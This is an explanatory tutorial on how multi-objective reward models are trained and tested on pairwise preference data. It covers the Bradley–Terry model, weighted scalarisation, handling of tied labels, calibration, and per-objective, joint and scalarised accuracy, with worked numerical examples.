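# Measuring the accuracy of multi-objective reward models on pairwise preference data

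## What is a multi-objective reward model, and what data tests it?

A reward model is a function trained to give higher scores to options that people prefer. An option might be a chatbot's answer to a question or a robot's sequence of movements. A multi-objective reward model gives each option several scores, one for each quality its designers care about, such as helpfulness and harmlessness for a chatbot's answer, or travel time and fuel use for a car's route. Developers use the scores to train AI systems and to pick the best of several candidate outputs. To test a reward model, they usually take pairs of options that people have already compared and count how often the scores rank a pair in the same order as people did.

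When answers are judged on more than one quality, the correct order can differ from one quality to another. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks a chatbot how to become a serial killer. Answer A refuses and warns of the legal risks. Answer B complies, and is more complete and better structured. B is the more helpful answer and A is the safer one. A model with separate scores for helpfulness and harmlessness gets this pair right if it scores B higher on helpfulness and A higher on harmlessness. A model with a single score can rank only one answer first, so it can't match both judgements. Most people would presumably call A better overall, but that is a further judgement, which depends on how much weight safety should have relative to helpfulness here.

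A per-objective label is a judgement on one named quality, and an overall label is a judgement of which option is better all things considered. A conflicting pair is one where each option is better on a different objective, as in the example above.

### The Bradley–Terry model

A preference pair is two options for the same prompt or situation, plus a label recording which one somebody preferred, or that the two tied. The policy is the system that developers train to earn high reward. In the survey by Winata, Zhao and colleagues (2024), *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, the policy is a generative model that takes in a prompt and returns text, images or speech. In robotics, the policy takes in observations and returns actions.

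*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a training loop that much later work follows. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots or Atari games and said which clip they preferred. A reward model learned from those choices, and a policy learned to score well on the reward model.

Getting from choices to scores takes an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. For a prompt x and two answers A and B, it sets the probability that a person prefers A to

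P(A ≻ B | x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r is the reward model's score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If A scores one point higher than B, the formula gives 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of three gives about 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

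Training runs the formula backwards. Write y⁺ for the answer that the person preferred and y⁻ for the other one. The loss over N pairs is

L = −(1/N) Σ log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

A pair whose preferred answer scores one point higher adds about 0.31 to the sum, and a pair whose preferred answer scores one point lower adds about 1.31. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the sum, which raises the scores of preferred answers and lowers the others. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. Because only the differences matter, adding 100 to every score changes no probability, and a score of 4 means nothing by itself. The text concludes that a reward model needs testing on held-out pairs (ones it did not train on), on calibration and on downstream behaviour.

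*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four assumptions behind the formula: preferences are transitive, a single number determines them, only the difference between scores matters, and nothing about the individual annotator carries over from pair to pair. The tutorial adds that real preferences often violate these assumptions. Multi-objective models only partly relax the single-number assumption, because a model with a Bradley–Terry loss for helpfulness still assumes that one number captures helpfulness.

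Labellers also make mistakes. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people make errors at some constant rate even when one clip is far better. Other errors are systematic. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. A model that learned this preference would agree with the labels while misjudging the answers.

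### From one score to several

With m objectives, the reward model outputs a vector:

r(x, y) = (r₁(x, y), …, rₘ(x, y)).

To rank options, or to train a policy in the ordinary way, developers need one number. Turning the vector into one number is called scalarisation, and the common method is a weighted sum:

R(x, y) = w₁r₁(x, y) + … + wₘrₘ(x, y).

In a made-up example for the serial-killer question, answer A (the refusal) scores 0 for helpfulness and 3 for harmlessness, and answer B scores 2 and −1. Let w be the weight on helpfulness and 1 − w the weight on harmlessness. With equal weights, A gets 1.5 and B gets 0.5, so A ranks higher. B ranks higher once w exceeds two thirds, even though the scores for each objective are still correct.

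A weight is meaningful only in relation to the scale of the score it multiplies. Multiplying every harmlessness score by ten leaves the harmlessness ordering unchanged but raises the helpfulness weight at which B overtakes A from about 0.67 to about 0.95. A helpfulness weight of 0.8 would therefore favour B on the old scale and A on the new one.

An alternative to a weighted sum is to maximise one objective while limiting another. Dai and colleagues' method maximises helpfulness while keeping average harm below a threshold, raising or lowering the penalty on harm during training. For comparison, they also tried a weighted sum, subtracting a fixed multiple of a harm score from a helpfulness score, with seven multiples from 0.01 to 100.

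### Three ways to train the scores

The most direct method is to collect labels for each objective and fit a separate Bradley–Terry loss to each set. Dai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rank the same answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, then trained a model on each set of rankings. Their harm model, which they call a cost model, also learns from crowdworkers' labels of each answer as safe or unsafe. Its loss pushes the scores of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it, as if it compared each answer with an imaginary one exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe. The threshold on harm requires a score with a meaningful zero, which an ordinary Bradley–Terry score lacks.

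*LexReward* (Cai, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses the same one-loss-per-objective design for Chinese legal answers, with dimensions for style, legal content and chain of reasoning. Rules or an AI judge, rather than people, scored each answer against a rubric, and the higher-scoring answer in each pair became the preferred one. The team trained one model per dimension, then merged the three by adding up their parameter changes. On a test of legal style, the merged model ordered 69.75% of pairs correctly, compared with 81.75% for the dedicated style model.

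Another method starts by learning from ratings rather than pairs. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) argued that turning ratings into pairs loses information, because two answers rated 1 and 5 produce the same label as two answers rated 2 and 3. Their model, ArmoRM, starts from an existing reward model based on Llama-3 8B, an open language model. They froze that network and trained a linear layer on top to predict 19 kinds of ratings from eight datasets, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. They trained the layer by minimising the squared error between predicted and actual ratings.

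The 19 scores still have to be weighted and combined. Most of them rose with verbosity, so the team first subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the others, choosing the multiple that brought the correlation with verbosity to zero. They then trained a small gating network that takes in only the prompt and outputs non-negative weights that sum to one. They trained it on ordinary preference pairs with a Bradley–Terry loss and kept everything else frozen. Because the weights depend on the prompt, safety should get a lot of weight for a question about serial killers and very little for a maths problem.

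*Multi-Head ProbeRM* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the frozen network and the linear readouts but drops the gate. It first trains a single-score model on about 95,000 preference pairs, then freezes it and fits five readouts, for accuracy, compliance with instructions, clarity, coverage and fidelity to context. Each readout is trained to predict the average of two ratings from 1 to 5, one from GPT-6.1-Sol and one from DeepSeek-4.1-flash. The final reward is the mean of the five scores. This makes it easy to see how much each one contributes, but the model can't give any dimension more weight when the prompt calls for it.

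Joint training uses overall labels and attribute ratings at the same time. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) take this approach in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* because overall labels are plentiful, while good ratings on several attributes are scarce. They put two output layers on one shared network. They train one layer to produce an overall score, using the Bradley–Terry loss, and the other to produce attribute scores, using squared error. The total loss is the sum of the two, so both kinds of data shape the shared network. The pairs and the ratings don't have to cover the same answers. Zhang and colleagues report that each layer improves the other.

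Their trained network can rank answers by the overall score, the mean of the attribute scores, or the average of the two. These methods can rank a given pair differently, so any report of the model's accuracy has to specify which one was used. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) also combines ratings with pairwise preferences. It masks missing ratings, so the rating loss for each answer covers only the annotated attributes.

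### Trajectories and named values

The same construction can compare trajectories (sequences of states and actions) instead of text, with values such as safety or comfort as the objectives. A trajectory's score is then the sum of the rewards for its steps, which is how Christiano and colleagues scored their clips.

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) works through a small example about driving. A route through the city centre is quick, but congestion burns fuel, so it scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability. A highway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. For a traveller who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability, the city totals −5.6 and the highway −5.4. The highway has the higher total even though the traveller cares more about efficiency and the city route is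 more efficient. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap of 0.2 gives a probability of only about 55% that the traveller prefers the highway.

Their method first learns what each value means in the domain, which they call the grounding, by fitting one Bradley–Terry loss per value. It then infers each agent's weights from the trajectories that agent chose. The agents share one grounding but have their own weights, since people can agree on which route is more sustainable and still disagree about how much that matters.

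Their comparisons also record how strongly one trajectory beats the other on the value, as a number between 0 and 1. The team proves that if these strengths are exact and a chain of comparisons links all the trajectories, a perfectly fitted reward equals the true one on those trajectories up to an added constant. This solves the units problem because it fixes the scale of each value. Exact strengths are easy to get in a simulator, where the programmer knows the true rewards. When people make the comparisons, the team suggests approximating the strengths from ratings.

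One of their two simulations has the same structure as the serial-killer question. A firefighter in a burning high-rise acts on two values, professionalism and proximity. Proximity here means saving as many lives as possible, no matter what. Evacuating people from a severe fire while knowing little about the building scores high on proximity but may score low on professionalism, because it puts the firefighter's life at risk.

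### Which pairs to test on

Test data comes with overall labels, per-objective labels, or ratings that a tester can convert into preference pairs. A few datasets have more than one of these. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) contains 166,800 preference comparisons of answers from Llama-family models. Annotators compared helpfulness and harmlessness separately and also gave a single preference that traded the two off. Because both kinds of label cover the same question-and-answer pairs, a tester can compare people's judgments of each quality with their overall choice on a given pair.

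HH-RLHF is an older, widely used dataset of about 160,000 samples. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) describes its helpfulness and harmlessness data as coming from separate collections of conversations, so a tester can measure accuracy on each objective but can't check whether a model gets both right on the same pair.

Overall labels are cheaper to collect, since one judgement covers everything, but people seem to agree on them less. When Dai and colleagues had crowdworkers label helpfulness and safety separately, the workers agreed with one another 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. Agreement fell to 61.65% when they gave a single overall preference. These figures come from one project with one set of guidelines, but the drop makes sense because an overall label requires each worker to decide how to weigh helpfulness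 against safety, and workers may weigh them differently.

In *HelpSteer* (2023), annotators rated each answer separately, from 0 to 4, on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A tester can turn two answers' ratings on any attribute into a preference pair, but needs a rule for ties. The attributes may also overlap. In the successor dataset, *HelpSteer2* (2024), helpfulness has a correlation of only 0.06 with verbosity but 0.94 with correctness, so a model that had learned only correctness would also appear to do well on helpfulness.

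Christiano and colleagues let people say that they could not compare two clips, and left those pairs out of the data. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, argue that this wastes information, because a person may decline to choose precisely when the objectives conflict. They keep "incomparable" as a fourth answer, alongside "first", "second" and "equal". In their extension of the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of "incomparable" tends to rise as the differences between two options vary more across objectives. If they are right about why people decline, a test set without such pairs underrepresents conflicting pairs, where several scores are most useful.

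Overall preference labels test whether a model's combined score ranks answers as people do when they weigh everything up. A model can pass this test even if its helpfulness score tracks something other than helpfulness. For example, ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a benchmark of chosen and rejected answers, against 83.6 for the single-score model that supplied its frozen network. That gain is in the combined score, so it doesn't show whether ArmoRM's honesty output tracks honesty. Per-objective labels test whether each score tracks its own quality, but they don't test the weights used to combine the scores. Per-objective ratings test the same thing and also measure the size of the difference, provided that raters use the scale consistently. They help test the weights only if the raters also gave an overall score. Testing the scores and weights together requires overall and per-objective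 labels on the same pairs, as in PKU-SafeRLHF.

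## How is accuracy defined for one objective?

Take one objective, such as helpfulness, and N pairs of answers where people have judged which is more helpful. Pairwise accuracy is the share of those pairs where the model gives the preferred answer the higher score:

accuracy = (1/N) Σ 1[r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) > r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻)].

The indicator 1[…] equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 when it is false. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the statement is true exactly when the model gives the preferred answer a probability above 50%. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework from ETH Zurich for comparing reward models, uses this definition of accuracy but calls it the "win rate". That name can be confusing because researchers also use it for how often one chatbot's answers beat another's.

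A model that scores answers at random gets 50% on average. A model that gets 30% has learned something about the labels but ranks most pairs backwards, so reversing the sign of its scores would bring it to 70%. A model that gives every answer the same score gets 0% rather than 50%, because the formula requires the preferred answer to score strictly higher.

### Discordance and Kendall's tau

Some papers report the same information in other forms. Discordance is the share of pairs that two orderings rank differently. Kendall's tau is a correlation coefficient that runs from −1 (the orderings disagree on every pair) to 1 (they agree on every pair).

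Suppose for now that there are no ties. Let C be the number of pairs that the model orders as people did, and D the number that it orders the other way. Since C + D = N, accuracy is C/N and discordance is D/N, or 1 − accuracy. Tau is the difference between the two:

τ = (C − D)/N = accuracy − (1 − accuracy) = 2 × accuracy − 1.

Suppose people rank four answers A, B, C, D from most to least helpful, and a model scores them 2.1, 0.4, 1.3 and −0.5. The model orders five of the six pairs correctly and gets only B and C the wrong way round. Its accuracy is 5/6, or 83%, its discordance is 17%, and its tau is 0.67. A tau of 0.5 is the same result as an accuracy of 75%, though it may look lower because random scoring gives an average tau of zero and an average accuracy of 50%.

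Kendall's tau normally covers every pair in a list, but many preference datasets have only one pair per prompt. The identity still holds for whichever pairs the tester counts.

### Tied labels

Accuracy is harder to define when the data include ties. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025) label a comparison on one value 1 if the first option is better, 0 if the second is better, and 0.5 if they are equal. They turn the model's two scores into a Bradley–Terry probability that the first option is better. The model agrees with the label if the probability and the label are both above 0.5, both below 0.5, or both exactly 0.5. Any other combination is an error. Discordance is the fraction of pairs with an error, and their coherence measure is one minus discordance, averaged over people.

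Requiring exactly equal scores for a tie is a problem because a model with continuous scores almost never gives two different options the same score. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) describes this problem in machine translation, where researchers test automatic quality metrics against scores from expert translators. Two metrics with continuous outputs, Metric-X and COMET-22, gave equal scores to only 0.1% to 1.3% of pairs, depending on the metric and the languages.

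Under the 2025 definition, nearly every tied label counts as an error, whatever the model has learned. If 20 labels in 100 are ties, accuracy can't exceed 80%. A model that correctly orders 72 of the other 80 pairs has an accuracy of 72%, although it was right 90% of the time when people had a preference.

Training handles ties much more sensibly than this accuracy measure does. For a label of 0.5, the usual loss is −½ log p − ½ log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.5, so training pulls the two scores together. A model that predicts p = 0.501 has learned the tie almost perfectly, but the accuracy measure still counts a full error.

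A later version of the definition has a different problem. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) defines discordance using weak orders, which are rankings that allow ties. In its notation, a ≼ b means that b is at least as good as a. For a pair listed as (a, b), the formula counts an error when a ≼ b is true in one ranking and false in the other.

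Suppose people judge a and b equal. Then a ≼ b is true for the label. If the model scores b higher, a ≼ b is also true for the model, so there is no error. If the model scores a higher, a ≼ b is false for the model, so there is an error. Listing the pair as (b, a) swaps the two results, so the same scores on the same tie are right or wrong depending on which option comes first in the dataset. The order doesn't matter when people strictly prefer one option and the model scores them differently.

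If 20 of 100 pairs are ties and a model gets the other 80 right, its accuracy could be anywhere from 80% to 100%, depending on the order in which the dataset lists the two items in each tied pair. Counting every pair in both orders removes this dependence. Each tie is then counted as right in one order and wrong in the other, so the model's accuracy is 90%.

Taken literally, the 2026 formula implies this. But the team also describes the indicator as 1 when the two preferences over a pair differ, which would fit the 2025 rule just as well. The choice of rule could greatly affect how the results are read. In a simulated driving task, the team's method reached a coherence of 0.748 for the value of comfort. If none of the labels were ties, the method ranked about 75% of pairs correctly. If a fifth were ties and the 2025 rule applied, it ranked about 94% of the untied pairs correctly.

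### Counting ties or dropping them

In machine translation, ties are too common to ignore. Deutsch and colleagues used expert scores based on the errors that translators marked, so two translations with no errors get the same score. These scores tied on 53% of English–German, 42% of Chinese–English and 44% of English–Russian pairs, and in most of these ties neither translation had an error. Ties should become more common as translation systems improve.

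Ties are probably also common when chatbot answers are labelled on a single objective. Two ordinary answers to a maths question are equally harmless, and two answers will often get the same rating on a five-point scale. People have more reasons to prefer one answer when they compare the two overall.

Deutsch and colleagues sort pairs into five groups. C and D are as before, and cover only pairs without a tie on either side. Tₕ is the number of pairs that only people tied, Tₘ the number that only the metric tied, and Tₕₘ the number that both tied. Their version of accuracy is

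accuracy = (C + Tₕₘ) / (C + D + Tₕ + Tₘ + Tₕₘ).

This is the 2025 value-systems rule in different notation, since it counts a pair with a tied label as correct only if the scores tie too. On its own, it therefore penalizes models with continuous scores just as much. Deutsch and colleagues add tie calibration, which treats any score gap at or below a threshold as a tie and chooses the threshold that gives the highest accuracy.

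The model in the earlier example had 72 correct pairs, 8 wrong pairs and 20 tied labels. If a threshold of 0.2 correctly marks 15 of the 20 tied pairs as ties, but also marks 6 of the 72 correct pairs as ties, the model now has 66 + 15 = 81 pairs right instead of 72. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.2 corresponds to a probability of 55%, so the threshold treats anything between 45% and 55% as a tie. The right threshold depends on the scale of the scores, so each model and each objective needs its own. Fitting the threshold on different pairs from those used for the final figure is also safer, because otherwise the test labels help choose the model's answers.

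A threshold helps only if the model's score gaps are smaller on tied pairs. Deutsch and colleagues give an example with six translations that people scored 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2. Metric A scores them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 1, so it finds all six ties and gets one of the nine other pairs wrong. Metric B scores them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, so it gets all nine right but misses every tie. The table applies four rules to this example.

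| Rule for ties | Metric A | Metric B |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the pairs that people tied | 8/9 = 89% | 9/9 = 100% |
| A tied label needs an exact tie in the scores | 14/15 = 93% | 9/15 = 60% |
| Weak-order formula, counting both orders | 14/15 = 93% | 12/15 = 80% |
| A tied label needs a gap within the best threshold | 14/15 = 93% | 10/15 = 67% |

Metric B has perfect accuracy and beats Metric A if the tester drops ties, but Metric A is far more accurate if ties count. Tie calibration barely helps Metric B, because its scores for equally good translations differ by as much as its scores for many unequal ones. With a threshold of 1, Metric B correctly identifies three of the ties but misjudges two pairs it had ranked correctly.

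Dropping ties still has advantages, because it is simple, keeps the chance level at 50%, and avoids having to decide how much a tied label means. Organisers of earlier translation competitions left out ties in people's scores partly because crowdsourced scores were unreliable, and Deutsch and colleagues argue for including ties now partly because expert scores are better. Labels for reward models often come from crowdworkers, whose ties may mean "these are equally good" or "I can't tell". Whether to drop ties also depends on what the model is for. If its only job is to pick between two answers that people think are equally good, either pick is fine. But if the model gives those answers very different scores, it has learned to value something that people didn't, and a test without ties can't detect this.

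A tester should not drop pairs because the model ties on them. In translation competitions, organisers calculated tau for each source sentence and averaged the results. When a metric gave every translation of a sentence the same score, tau was undefined and the sentence was left out of the average. Deutsch and colleagues showed how to exploit this by rounding Metric-X's scores into a few equal-width buckets. This produced ties on the harder sentences and raised the average correlation by a large margin, even though the metric had only become coarser.

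Reward models can also produce ties when they use a short rating scale. The model in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) gives each answer a probability for every rating from 1 to 9. Its score is normally the average rating, weighted by those probabilities. Using the single most likely rating instead lowered performance by 8.7% to 17.5%, mainly because many answers tied.

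Counting ties also changes the chance level. With 20 ties in 100 pairs, a model with random continuous scores gets about 40%, and a model that calls every pair a tie gets 20%. On the English–German data, calling every pair a tie would get 53%, so Deutsch and colleagues suggest evaluating ties and orderings separately. For ties, precision is the share of the metric's ties that people also tied, Tₕₘ/(Tₕₘ + Tₘ), and recall is the share of people's ties that the metric also tied, Tₕₘ/(Tₕₘ + Tₕ). A metric that ties every pair has perfect recall but poor precision.

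### Picking one answer out of several

Choosing the best of many candidate answers is harder than ordering two, and one-against-many accuracy tests it more directly. Each prompt has one preferred answer and K others, and the model is right only if the preferred answer scores higher than all of them:

accuracy = (1/N) Σ 1[r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) > r(xᵢ, yᵢⱼ) for every j = 1, …, K].

With random scores, each of the K + 1 answers is equally likely to come top, so the chance level is 1/(K + 1). For three rivals that is 25%. This is higher than the 12.5% you would get by multiplying three 50% chances, because the comparisons aren't independent. If the preferred answer happens to get a high score, it is likely to beat all three. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models on RewardBench 2, which uses this format with four candidate answers per prompt, except in one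 category on ties.

Pairwise accuracy limits the range of one-against-many accuracy but doesn't determine it. Suppose each prompt has one preferred answer and three rivals, and a model gets 90% of the comparisons between preferred answers and rivals right. If the preferred answer loses to all three rivals whenever the model makes an error, the model picks the preferred answer on 90% of prompts. If every error falls on a different prompt, the model fails on 30% of prompts and its accuracy is 70%. A drop from 90% to 70% between a two-answer benchmark and a four-answer one could therefore come entirely from the format.

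Best-of-N accuracy allows more than one correct answer. The model scores N candidates for a prompt, and the tester checks whether the top-scoring one is good enough. The chance level is the average share of candidates that are good enough. When exactly one candidate is good enough, best-of-N accuracy is the same as one-against-many accuracy with K = N − 1.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* reports both measures on a role-play test of 500 questions, each with five to ten answers labelled good, normal or bad. Picking at random gets 50% of pairs right and selects a good answer for 25.5% of questions. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model, trained on role-play and general data, got 73.8% of pairs right and picked a good answer for 51.2% of questions. As a share of the distance from chance to perfect, these results are about 48% and 34%, so the model still looks weaker at picking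 a good answer, but the gap is smaller than in the raw figures.

The same test shows that the two measures can rank models differently. A Bradley–Terry model with an added margin in its loss got 75.3% of pairs right and picked a good answer for 53.4% of questions. The team's basic model scored lower on pairs, at 74.4%, but higher on questions, at 54.1%. The difference on the second measure is only three or four questions out of 500, so it is weak evidence about which model is better.

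The team also counted how often the top-scoring answer was not bad, and how often the bottom-scoring answer was bad. The Bradley–Terry model's bottom-scoring answer was bad 86.0% of the time, but picking at random gets 68.7% because most of the answers were bad.

### The probabilities behind an ordering

Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher. The size of the gap between the scores doesn't matter, for correct predictions or for errors, and neither does the harm an error would do. Multiplying every score by four leaves accuracy unchanged because the order stays the same, but a gap of 1 becomes a gap of 4, and the implied probability that the higher-scoring answer is preferred rises from 73% to 98%.

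Suppose two models get the same 8 of 10 pairs right, so both have an accuracy of 80%. The first model's scores always differ by 1 between the two answers in a pair, and the second model's scores always differ by 4. The second model's scores imply that people should agree with it 98% of the time, but they agree with it only 80% of the time.

Log loss reflects this difference. It is the Bradley–Terry training loss calculated on held-out pairs, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the preferred answer. The cautious model has a log loss of 0.51 and the bold model 0.82. By this measure, the bold model is worse than a model that gives every pair a probability of 50%, which has a log loss of 0.69. The bold model's two confident mistakes have a loss of about 4 each, which outweighs its gains on the eight pairs it got right.

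Log loss mixes two things, though, since a model can do badly because it orders pairs badly or because its probabilities are off. Expected calibration error isolates the second. The tester sorts predictions into M bins by probability, for example 50–60%, 60–70% and so on. In each bin Bₘ, the tester compares the average predicted probability with how often the predicted event happened, and then averages the differences, weighting each bin by its share of the n predictions:

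calibration error = Σ (|Bₘ|/n) × |observed frequency in Bₘ − average prediction in Bₘ|.

The calibration error is about 0.07 for the cautious model (the difference between 80% and 73%) and about 0.18 for the bold model. A model that gives every pair 50% is useless, but its calibration error is zero if each pair counts in both orders. Testers therefore report calibration alongside accuracy.

The tester has to count each pair in both orders because preference datasets usually put the preferred answer first. If the tester uses only that order, people prefer the first answer 100% of the time in every bin, and the comparison is meaningless. The cautious model would have a calibration error of 0.36 instead of 0.07. Even a model that gave 80% to its choice on every pair, and was right 80% of the time, would have an error of 0.32.

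*RewardUQ* therefore adds a flipped copy of every pair, with the opposite label. For the cautious model, the bin at 73% then holds the eight pairs it got right and flipped copies of the two it got wrong, so the observed frequency is 80%, which is correct. The bin at 27% holds the rest, and its observed frequency is 20%. Flipping doesn't change accuracy if there are no ties, because a model that gets a pair right also gets its flipped copy right.

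Calibration is especially useful when labels are noisy, because even a model with the correct scores will not have perfect accuracy. If people choose as the Bradley–Terry formula describes, a model with the correct scores will match their choice only 73% of the time on pairs with a score gap of 1. No model could do better on those pairs, and a well-calibrated model's scores would reflect this limit.

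### Calibration results from 2026

*RewardUQ* compares four ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty, including training several copies and measuring their disagreement. The team trained models on about 62,000 preference pairs and tested them on RewardBench. For two base models, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, all four methods had a calibration error below 0.1. That is fairly good, but the team chose the training settings partly by requiring an error of at most 0.05 on validation data, so the result doesn't show how well calibrated a reward model would be without such screening. The smaller model's probabilities mostly stayed near 50%, and smaller models tended to be slightly overconfident when their probabilities were further from 50%.

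The framework also gives each answer a range of plausible scores, and a prediction counts as confident if the two answers' ranges don't overlap. This can distinguish between models with the same accuracy. In one of its numerical examples, two models each get 100 of 110 pairs right, but the first is confident in 2 of its 10 errors and the second in all 10. A developer who sent every unconfident prediction to a person for checking could catch 8 of the first model's mistakes and none of the second's.

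*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* reports larger differences between models. On RewardBench, a general-purpose language model with 32 billion parameters had a calibration error of 26.72%. Training it as a reward model over ratings from 1 to 9 reduced the error to 10.62%. A further method, which used labels of good, normal and bad to tie the ratings to absolute quality, reduced it to 5.18%. These figures aren't comparable with those from *RewardUQ*, because the team grouped the ratings into the three quality levels and measured calibration on those levels instead of on pairs.

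Accuracy in the same calibration test rose from 69.56% to 81.04% and then to 90.90%, which suggests that accuracy and calibration improve together. In the team's main results, however, the quality labels lowered the 32-billion-parameter model's RewardBench score from 91.3% to 88.9%. The two sets of accuracy figures presumably differ because the calibration test uses quality levels. If so, the extra training made the ratings more trustworthy measures of quality but made the model slightly worse at ordering pairs.

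Thies and colleagues compared calibration and accuracy across many reward models on RewardBench 2. They converted each model's scores for four answers into probabilities that each answer was the best, by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all four exponentials. With two answers, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. Models with better calibration generally had higher accuracy. The correlation was strongest for safety and for spotting off-topic answers, and weakest for maths and for following precise instructions. They suggest that confidence tracks correctness less closely in maths because a small slip can make an answer completely wrong.

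Thies and colleagues also prove that good calibration on pairs doesn't guarantee good calibration on longer rankings. In one of their examples, three items are equally likely to come in any order. A model assigns probability 1/3 to the order 1, 2, 3, another 1/3 to the reverse order, and 1/12 to each of the other four. Every pairwise probability is then 1/2, which is correct, but the model's probability that item 2 comes first is 1/6, when the true chance is 1/3. This can't happen with a reward model that gives each answer one score, because equal pairwise probabilities would force the three scores to be equal. But they show that the general result also holds for such models when predictions are pooled over many prompts.

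Poor calibration is often easier to fix than poor accuracy. Peng, Qi and colleagues (*WildReward*, 2026) trained a reward model on users' reactions in real chatbot conversations and used the gap between two scores as a measure of confidence. They converted gaps to probabilities with σ(a × gap + b), fitting a and b on half of a benchmark and testing on the other half. If a is positive and b is zero, this stretches or shrinks the gaps without changing which response scores higher, so calibration can improve while accuracy stays the same. If b isn't zero and the gap is signed, the probabilities for the two orders of a pair don't add up to one.

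Peng and colleagues found a strong positive relationship between confidence and accuracy. They also measured accuracy on only the pairs whose gap exceeded a threshold, along with the share of pairs that remained. Tie calibration also separates pairs by a gap threshold, but here a small gap means the model gives no answer, and a person or a stronger model could decide instead. Accuracy calculated this way should be reported with the share of remaining pairs, because a model that answers only the easiest tenth of the pairs can look very accurate.

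## How is accuracy defined for several objectives at once?

A reward model that scores several qualities of an answer can be right about one and wrong about another. Testers can turn such mixed results into an accuracy figure in four ways, which require different labels.

Per-objective accuracy is ordinary pairwise accuracy for one objective at a time. If Nₖ pairs have a label for objective k, then

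aₖ = (1/Nₖ) Σ 1[score k orders the pair as the label for objective k does].

The pairs can differ from one objective to the next.

Mean accuracy is the average of these figures over the m objectives, (a₁ + … + aₘ)/m, and needs the same labels.

Joint accuracy is the share of pairs on which the model is right about every labelled objective:

joint accuracy = (1/N) Σ 1[score k orders the pair as label k does, for every labelled k].

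It needs labels for all the objectives on the same pairs, which PKU-SafeRLHF has and HH-RLHF lacks.

Scalarised accuracy is the share of pairs where the answer with the higher combined score is also the one preferred in the overall label. If Δₖ is answer A's score minus answer B's on objective k, and wₖ is that objective's weight, then the combined score is higher for A when w₁Δ₁ + … + wₘΔₘ is positive and higher for B when it is negative. Calculating scalarised accuracy requires overall labels and a set of weights, but no per-objective labels.

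Many benchmarks have only overall labels, so developers often report only scalarised accuracy out of the four. Wang and colleagues, for example, tested Multi-Head ProbeRM on benchmarks that include 1,000 pairs of answers from educational applications, labelled only with which answer people preferred overall.

### A worked example

The table shows five made-up pairs. The score gaps are A's score minus B's, so a positive gap means the model ranks A higher on that objective. The last three columns show which answer has the higher combined score under three sets of weights, with the helpfulness weight listed first.

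| Pair | Helpfulness gap | Harmlessness gap | Helpfulness label | Harmlessness label | Overall label | Both scores right? | (0.75, 0.25) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.25, 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.5 | A | A | A | Yes | A | A | A |
| 2 | 1.0 | −1.5 | A | B | B | Yes | A | B | B |
| 3 | 0.4 | −0.2 | B | B | B | No | A | A | B |
| 4 | −1.2 | 0.8 | B | A | A | Yes | B | B | A |
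| 5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | A | B | B | No | A | A | A |
| Accuracy | | | 80% | 80% | | 60% | 20% | 40% | 80% |

The helpfulness score is wrong only on pair 3, and the harmlessness score is wrong only on pair 5. Accuracy is therefore 80% on each objective, and the mean is also 80%. Joint accuracy is 60% because the two errors fall on different pairs. If both errors had fallen on the same pair, joint accuracy would have been 80% and the per-objective accuracies would have been unchanged.

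When all the labels are on the same pairs, joint accuracy can't exceed the lowest per-objective accuracy or fall below one minus the sum of the error rates. For two objectives at 80% accuracy each, joint accuracy is therefore between 60% (1 − 0.2 − 0.2) and 80%.

Scalarised accuracy ranges from 20% to 80% depending on the weights, even though the scores stay the same. It is 80% when the helpfulness weight is below one third, 60% between one third and 0.4, 40% between 0.4 and 0.6, and 20% above 0.6. The overall labels in this example always match the harmlessness labels, so the model does best when harmlessness has most of the weight. The model gets pair 5 wrong whatever the weights, because both scores favour A and the overall label is B. Rescaling one objective's scores would move these thresholds, and people may disagree about which weights are right.

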